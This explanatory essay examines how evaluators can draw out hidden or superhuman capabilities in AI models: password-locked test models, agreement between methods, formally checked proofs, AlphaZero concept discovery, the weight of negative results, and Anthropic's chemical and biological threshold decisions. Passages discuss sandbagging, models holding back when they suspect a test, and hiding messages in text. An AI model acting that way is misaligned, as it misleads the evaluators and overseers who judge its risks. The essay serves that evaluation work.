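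None of the 33 models was password-locked, and the comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. Still, a method that reads activations might find a planted capability by detecting traces of the fine-tuning that planted it. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces, but sometimes made it harder to teach the model the intended behavior.

### Checking one method against another

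An evaluator may be inclined to trust several methods that give the same answers, and there is some mathematical support for doing so. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) showed how to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from their predictions alone.

The idea is simplest for three methods that answer yes-no questions and make independent mistakes. Let $c_i$ be twice the accuracy of method $i$ minus one, and let $m_{ij}$ be twice the rate at which methods $i$ and $j$ agree minus one. If each method is equally accurate on both kinds of question, then $m_{ij} = c_i c_j$, and therefore

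$$c_1^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

Suppose methods 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, methods 1 and 3 on 66%, and methods 2 and 3 on 62%. The formula gives $c_1 = 0.8$, so method 1 is right 90% of the time. (It could also be right 10% of the time, since the formula only gives the square. The evaluator has to assume that the methods do better than chance.)

This can work well. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also used logical rules, such as the rule that one thing can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. Its estimates on four real datasets were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

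But the formula would give the same result if all three methods were following a professor whose opinions were random. Method 1 would then match the professor 90% of the time and be right only half the time. More generally, agreement is misleading when methods share mistakes. For two methods answering yes-no questions, *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula equivalent to

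$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = e - 2s,$$

where $e$ is how often the second method is wrong and $s$ is how often both are wrong. If the second method is wrong on 20% of questions and the first makes all the same mistakes, their rate of agreement will overstate the first method's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Methods that look unrelated can make many of the same mistakes. CCS searches for consistent answers and PCA for the largest variation, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that they make similar predictions. Both could also end up detecting the random words "Banana" and "Shed". On the PolitiFact statements, CCS and even the probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning more than accuracy, so agreement between them would not have revealed the error.

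Using a different model may not help enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on a large set of four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An evaluator could measure this overlap on a rehearsal task. For example, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one is wrong. The evaluator could not do this on the dangerous task, because there would be no way to tell which answers were wrong.

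Disagreement is more informative, because if two methods contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But the evaluator may blame the wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial assistant, taking the majority of ten votes for each example. On every benchmark they compared, this worked worse than training on the labels Llama had produced with ICM. An evaluator who used GPT-4o's labels as the answer key would have counted some of ICM's correct labels as errors. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model grades others. Each grader tended to underrate models more accurate than itself. It also tended to overrate less accurate ones, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

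## What changes when the capability is new or exceeds human skill?

Rehearsals and planted capabilities test an elicitation method against performance that someone has already seen. But a model may be able to do things no person can, and the evaluator's options then depend on whether people can check the result. Mathematicians can now check proofs they could not have found. In other fields, experts may be unable to solve a problem or judge a proposed solution. A skill may also be so unfamiliar that nobody has thought to test for it.

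### Proofs that people can check but not produce

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, unproven since 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts to write the proof for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore published only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

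The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers had checked the proof by the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the file proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers found every step valid.

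None of this required anyone to understand the proof. By contrast, mathematicians are still going through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it holds up, proving the Riemann hypothesis was within human reach.

The proof also doesn't show what Claude can do by itself. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role over many attempts, whereas almost all of the results OpenAI released in October came from a simple prompt. An evaluator would have to decide whether to test the model alone or with an expert's help.

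An evaluator with a proof checker can measure a success rate on problems nobody has solved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports an attempt at this on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best AI agent solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. Nobody knows how many of the other 344 the model could have solved with better elicitation.

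A proof checker certifies the formal proof, which may differ from the model's written explanation. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies an estimate that is stronger in the paper than in the code, so checking the code doesn't verify the paper's proof. Anders Hansen, who led that study, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

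A similar gap could matter in a dangerous-capability test. If a model breaks into a practice network, that doesn't show that a person could do the same by following its written instructions.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the real problem. When OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, a committee of five physicists made this check. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public collection have even a Lean formalization.

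### When people can neither demonstrate nor judge

Without a reliable check, an evaluator might fall back on the best human demonstrations available. Redwood Research argues that these could make a model worse. The loss in supervised fine-tuning contains no term for how good an answer is. Averaged over many demonstrations, it is lowest when

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x),$$

that is, when the model gives every answer the same probability as the human experts do. Suppose the experts solve 60% of the problems and the model could solve 80% by a method of its own. If it learned to imitate them perfectly, its score would drop to 60%. The loss would keep falling during training, so it would give no warning.

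This could already happen with models that are not generally better than people. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans would presumably check less often, and might do worse. A model may also have advantages over people, such as guessing who runs an anonymous account from the writing style. A human tester in a hurry would be unlikely to demonstrate this skill.

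People can partly make up for having less skill than a model by taking longer. They might spend a week preparing or judging an action that a model produces in five minutes, so Redwood Research thinks the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people. Reinforcement learning can also discover strategies that nobody would demonstrate, but there may be too many possible strategies to search through. For example, there are many ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and people may not be able to guess which ones a model is good at.

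Redwood Research also notes that researchers can test an elicitation method only up to a level of performance they can already observe. For a password-locked model, that level is its score with the password. If the model can do better than that, a method might pass the test without eliciting the model's full ability. Oak, a model in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, may be an example, since a single demonstration raised its capture-the-flag score by more than the password did.

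Some abilities may be impossible to plant in a test model. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns continually while it works and has practiced this over several days. It might also be able to learn over a month, even though developers had no way to train it to do so. Developers couldn't build a test model with a known level of this ability, so they couldn't find out whether their methods would reveal it.

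The evidence that a model can learn to outperform its teacher only partly answers the argument about imitation. Strong students in OpenAI's experiments may have outperformed their weak teachers because the teachers' scattered mistakes were hard to learn. A consistent human method is much easier to copy, even if it isn't the best one for the model.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. A search procedure looked ahead from the moves its neural network rated highly, and the network learned from the moves the search selected and from the results of the games. AlphaZero shows that training can produce skill well beyond human level when the reward comes from a reliable measure of success. This is consistent with Redwood Research's argument, which concerns human demonstrations and human graders.

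### How researchers found new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts that people didn't already know and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training and picked positions in which the stronger version preferred a different move. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each one, they took the sequence of moves AlphaZero's search had chosen and compared it with sequences the search considered worse. They then looked for a vector $v$ that solves

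$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and rejected sequences. The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly a position expresses the concept, so the condition requires the chosen sequence to express it at least as strongly as the rejected one after every move. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, favors vectors that use few activations. A vector of zeros would solve the problem as written, so the working method must need another condition, such as a minimum difference. If the chosen sequence worked by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

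The comparison needs no human labels, because the search has already sorted the plans into better and worse. The researchers also tested the approach on concepts people had labeled. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in one late layer the conditions held for 99% of new examples of concepts about pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and only 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

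Most of the vectors were not worth showing to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability. For each concept, they found positions that expressed it and chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's choices on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, students learned much more from these positions than from random ones taken from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

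The researchers then filtered for novelty. They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. From each set they computed a list of directions, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero and $u_i^h$ for humans, and measured how well $k$ of them could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

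A positive score means the human games leave a larger error. A concept was kept only if its score was positive for every $k$ tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Four leading grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to these and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

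| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which let it sacrifice its queen later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept called another of its ideas useful but "not natural".

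Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their published counts imply a standard error of about 0.3 or more. Even with the larger error, the gain is unlikely to be pure luck. A more serious problem is that no grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general.

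### What chess provided

The rules of chess are exact, so a computer can play out any plan and work out where it leads. AlphaZero's search could therefore rank plans more reliably than any person. The researchers also had a large supply of AlphaZero's games, and saved versions of the program from throughout its training, which they used as students.

Of the dangerous domains, cybersecurity best allows repeated trial and error, because an evaluator can reset a practice network and try one attack after another. In biology and chemistry, no simulator can reliably predict the outcome of an arbitrary laboratory procedure, so comparing two plans may require carrying out both. Accurate calculations about nuclear weapons would probably be secret. In AI research, it can take months to find out which of two plans was better.

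AlphaZero was also already playing far better than the grandmasters, and the researchers used its moves as the correct answers. They found knowledge behind a visible ability. But an evaluator worried about a hidden capability has to find an ability that the model isn't using, and might have no examples of good performance to learn from.

### Can a new capability be salient?

Label-free methods depend on the right concept being salient to the model, and a new concept might not be, though evidence from chess is somewhat encouraging. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. A network can evidently learn to represent a concept because it is useful, without anyone naming it or pointing it out. Language models can also outperform people on a familiar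 question, as one did when it used its own labels to identify bloggers' gender.

But a new concept may have no ordinary word, like "male" or "female", that an evaluator can put in a prompt. Schut and colleagues note that any description of a new chess concept will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new one may need a new term. They had trouble explaining what some of their puzzles had in common. A language model learns mostly from human writing, so its familiar concepts would also compete with the new one. A model that can fail to settle on a preference for poems about the sun could easily miss an idea that nobody has written about.

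The answer probably depends on whether the concept being tested is new, as well as whether the skill is. A model that is unusually good at recognizing valid proofs might still represent validity strongly, because people have written so much about it. A new concept is harder to elicit with a prompt because it has no name. In chess, the search got around this by providing pairs of plans that differed in the relevant way. Neither chess study tested this on a language model, so they are only indirect evidence.

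### Abilities nobody has thought to test for

An evaluator can also have a model propose the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model act as a scientist and invent open-ended tasks for another model, or for itself. The method also scores the answers automatically, and in large surveys people mostly agreed with the scores. It revealed thousands of capabilities and some surprising failures in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

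Using a scientist model to propose tasks can cover far more tasks than a human team could, but it has trouble with the most unfamiliar skills because the scientist model has to think of each task and has learned from much the same human writing as other models. The surveys support the scoring only on tasks that people can judge. If a model invented a new way to attack a network and the scorer didn't recognize it, the scorer could mark the answer as a failure.

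In mathematics, developers can try a model on many open problems. OpenAI's October release came from work of this kind. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in the release, while Understanding AI counts 706. Experts' expectations would have been a poor guide to which problems to include. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that a model or person would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

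It therefore makes sense to include tasks that seem far too hard, especially when a program can easily check the answers. In cybersecurity, for example, an evaluator could let a model look for unknown weaknesses in copies of real software. Success in mathematics can't replace such tests because, according to Understanding AI, the ability may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming.

Even a long list of open problems contains only questions that someone has thought to ask. Searching for the steering vectors with the largest effects avoids this limit, but someone still has to recognize a skill they have never seen.

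## What does it show if every available method finds nothing?

An evaluator may try every available method and find no sign of a dangerous capability. How much this result shows depends on how likely the methods were to find the capability if the model had it. Without training data for the task, the evaluator usually doesn't know how likely that was.

### How far to lower the estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a chance $p$ that the model has the capability. The method reports the capability in a fraction $d$ of the models that have it (the detection rate) and in a fraction $f$ of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). If the method finds nothing, the chance that the capability is there anyway is

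$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If 200 of 1,000 models have the capability, $p$ is 20%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method finds nothing in 720 of the 800 models without it. The table shows the results at three detection rates.

| Detection rate | Capable models missed | All negative results | Chance that the capability is present |
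|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 740 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 820 | 12.2% |
| 10% | 180 | 900 | 20% |

In the last row, the method reports the capability equally often whether or not a model has it, so a negative result changes nothing.

Evaluators can estimate a method's detection rate by trying it on models with planted capabilities, but testing only a few models gives a rough estimate. If the method found nine out of ten planted capabilities, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. At that rate, a negative result would still leave an 11% chance that the model has the capability. This figure also assumes that the real capability is no harder to find than the planted ones.

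The starting estimate is also a judgment. If it were 60% instead of 20%, a negative result from a method with a 50% detection rate would still leave a 45% chance that the model has the capability. A new model that improves on one already close to a danger threshold deserves a high starting estimate, so the same negative result should be less reassuring.

### Why ten failures may count as one

If several methods make independent mistakes, evidence from their negative results accumulates quickly. Each negative result from a method with a 50% detection rate multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. Four of them would lower a 20% chance to 2.3%, which is a larger drop than one negative result from the 90% method would produce.

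But the methods may all miss the same models. Suppose half of the capable models hide the capability in a way that defeats every method. Each method flags only 10% of these models, the same rate as for models without the capability. It flags 90% of the other capable models, so its overall detection rate is still 50%.

| Methods that found nothing | Chance if the methods are independent | Chance if they share the blind spot |
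|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 11.1% |

With the shared blind spot, the chance that a model has the capability never falls below 11.1%, however many methods find nothing. The 100 well-hidden models produce the same test results as the 800 incapable ones, and 100 out of 900 is 11.1%. An evaluator who multiplied ten results as if they were independent would understate the chance by a factor of about 160.

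If a model held back whenever it suspected a test, every method that relies on its answers could fail together. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. This suspicion doesn't show that the models were holding back, but Anthropic says it makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

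### Three different claims

After a negative result, a developer might make any of these claims:

- The model will not show the capability unless someone tries to bring it out.
- A particular kind of misuser could not bring it out.
- The model lacks the capability.

To support the claim about ordinary use, the evaluator needs a large sample of realistic conversations and doesn't have to try to elicit the capability. If the capability never appears in 10,000 conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about one in 3,300. That would still allow about 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations. The model must also be unable to tell the test conversations from real use.

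To conclude that a misuser would also fail, an evaluator must have tried at least as hard as the misuser would, with the same access to the model and at least as much skill, time, computing power and data. Missing data matters less if the misuser can't get it either. A terrorist group would probably have no more access to classified weapon designs than a developer has. But a government with its own designs could fine-tune a stolen copy of the model on them, and the developer's failure to find the capability would be little evidence of how well that would work.

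A single evaluator may also miss a prompt that one of many possible misusers would find. If 1,000 groups each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a prompt that works, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, but a single evaluator of equal skill would almost certainly fail. Elicitation methods also improve, so a claim that was true at release can later become false.

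The claim that the model lacks the capability is the hardest to support. The best evidence is that the model still fails on held-out problems after fine-tuning on plenty of good demonstrations. If there are no demonstrations of the dangerous task, the evaluator can look for an easier, safer task that any model with the dangerous capability could do. If the model fails that task even after thorough fine-tuning, it probably lacks the dangerous capability. This argument works only if the dangerous capability requires the ability to do the easier task, and it no longer helps once the model can do that task.

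### How Anthropic decided that a threshold was not crossed

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few world-leading specialists to develop and deploy such a weapon. The threshold therefore depends on what an unusually capable misuser could do with the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Experts had tried to get help with weapons from a version of the model whose safeguards against harmful requests had been removed. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, had also planned attack scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

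The strongest sign that the model might cross the threshold came from a harmless proxy task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three specialized in plant diseases and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

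With only six teams, this result would happen one time in five even if generalists and specialists were equally good, so it is weak evidence that the generalists were better. It does suggest that the specialists' advantage was small. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how large that advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic also used two automated tests from Dyno Therapeutics. In one, Mythos 5 had to predict a measured property of RNA sequences and design sequences that scored higher. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at prediction. Anthropic describes the skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so failure would have been good evidence that the model couldn't design them.

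The decision therefore rested largely on weaknesses that people noticed while using the model. It rarely produced new ideas, its designs were too complicated, and it sometimes carried out plans even after finding flaws in them. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory before release whether the designs would work.

Weaknesses like these may partly reflect a failure to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic expected better prompting and software to reduce some of them, such as invented citations. The chemical and biological tests it describes relied on skilled users, tools and the removal of safeguards rather than fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task.

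Anthropic also gave the difficulty of elicitation as a reason for its decision. Getting the best scientific work out of the model takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and, often, repeated attempts. This is reassuring about ordinary misusers but less so about CB-2, since a well-resourced team is the kind of misuser most likely to meet all three requirements.

### Later models and the same threshold

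Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Experts rated the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median rating among biologists was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

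A second version of the crop exercise had five teams. The specialists scored slightly higher this time, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

The experts used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, which may have been less capable than the released model. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses on which it based its decision were somewhat worse in this version. It saw similar weaknesses in the released model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. An evaluator who removes a model's safeguards therefore has to check that the altered model is otherwise as capable as the original.

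Grading also caused problems. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a virology task, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 of an earlier model. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps in the marking scheme, not to a loss of capability. In September, Anthropic said it would retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades safety screening, because the grader might reject designs that could work and accept some that would not.

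In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from another planning exercise, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model.

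Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. If no realistic result would count as positive, the detection rate in the probability calculation is zero, and a conclusion that the threshold has not been crossed is no evidence that it hasn't. The threshold also changed during the year, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. They can reveal poor judgment that an automated test would miss, but they involve few participants, who may be less skilled at using the model than someone determined to misuse it would eventually become.

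### When a developer can't rule a capability out

A developer can wait for evidence that a model is dangerous before applying safeguards, or apply them until it has evidence that the model is not dangerous. Anthropic takes the second approach for its lower threshold, CB-1, which covers helping people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5 crosses this threshold, but treats the model as if it does.

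Anthropic has already released one model, Claude Opus 4, with its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that would require them (*System card*, 2025). These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's parameters.

Anthropic has not classified any of its Mythos models as crossing the CB-2 threshold, but it has added safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and organizations can apply for access to Mythos.

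In July 2025, OpenAI also applied its "High" safeguards for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss came closer to providing the evidence needed for a claim about what misusers could do.

A similar disagreement arose over Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which applies if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress, with a factor of two as the benchmark. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic therefore could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

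Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to eliciting a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating them, including because of sandbagging. They also commit to matching the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. Fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

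The code's requirement to match misusers suits the claim that evaluators most often need to make. But a developer can use the best methods available and still have a low detection rate. If the demonstrations are secret, the requirement doesn't give the developer access to them, and nobody knows how much the state-of-the-art alternatives miss.

### What precaution costs

Let $p$ be the chance that the capability is present after testing, $B$ the average harm that safeguards would prevent if it is present, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

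$$pB > C.$$

In the illustrative example, a 90% detection rate left a 2.7% chance that the model had the capability, so the harm prevented by precautions would have to be more than 37 times their cost to justify them. With a 50% detection rate, it would have to be just over eight times the cost. For a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, the harm could easily be large enough in either case. A developer that doesn't know its detection rate therefore has a good reason to be cautious even when its tests find nothing.

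Some evidence suggests that people would try to misuse such a capability. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company says it blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The statement doesn't show how much the models could have helped them.

Safeguards can also fail, which lowers $B$. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months. In June, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated government making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. Blocking requests to the public version would not prevent such a theft.

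Precaution mostly burdens harmless users. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers passed many biology questions to an older model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still restricting fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocks most biology research tasks.

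If misusers are rare, most of the people blocked by even a good classifier will be harmless. Suppose ten in a million users want to build a weapon, and the classifier catches nine of them but also blocks 1% of everyone else. It will block about 1,100 harmless users for each misuser it stops. Vetting organizations for fuller access reduces these mistaken blocks, but a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

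The model may be harmless. If a developer restricted every model with a 12.2% chance of being dangerous, about seven in eight of those restrictions would be unnecessary, and the developer would need a better test to tell which ones.

Precaution may also weaken the incentive to develop that test. Anthropic says it may analyze a threshold in less detail when the safeguards meant for models that cross it are already in place, because whether the model has crossed it then matters less to the overall assessment of risk. This saves effort while the safeguards work, but if they fail or someone steals the model, the developer will need to know what the model can do and may have stopped investigating.
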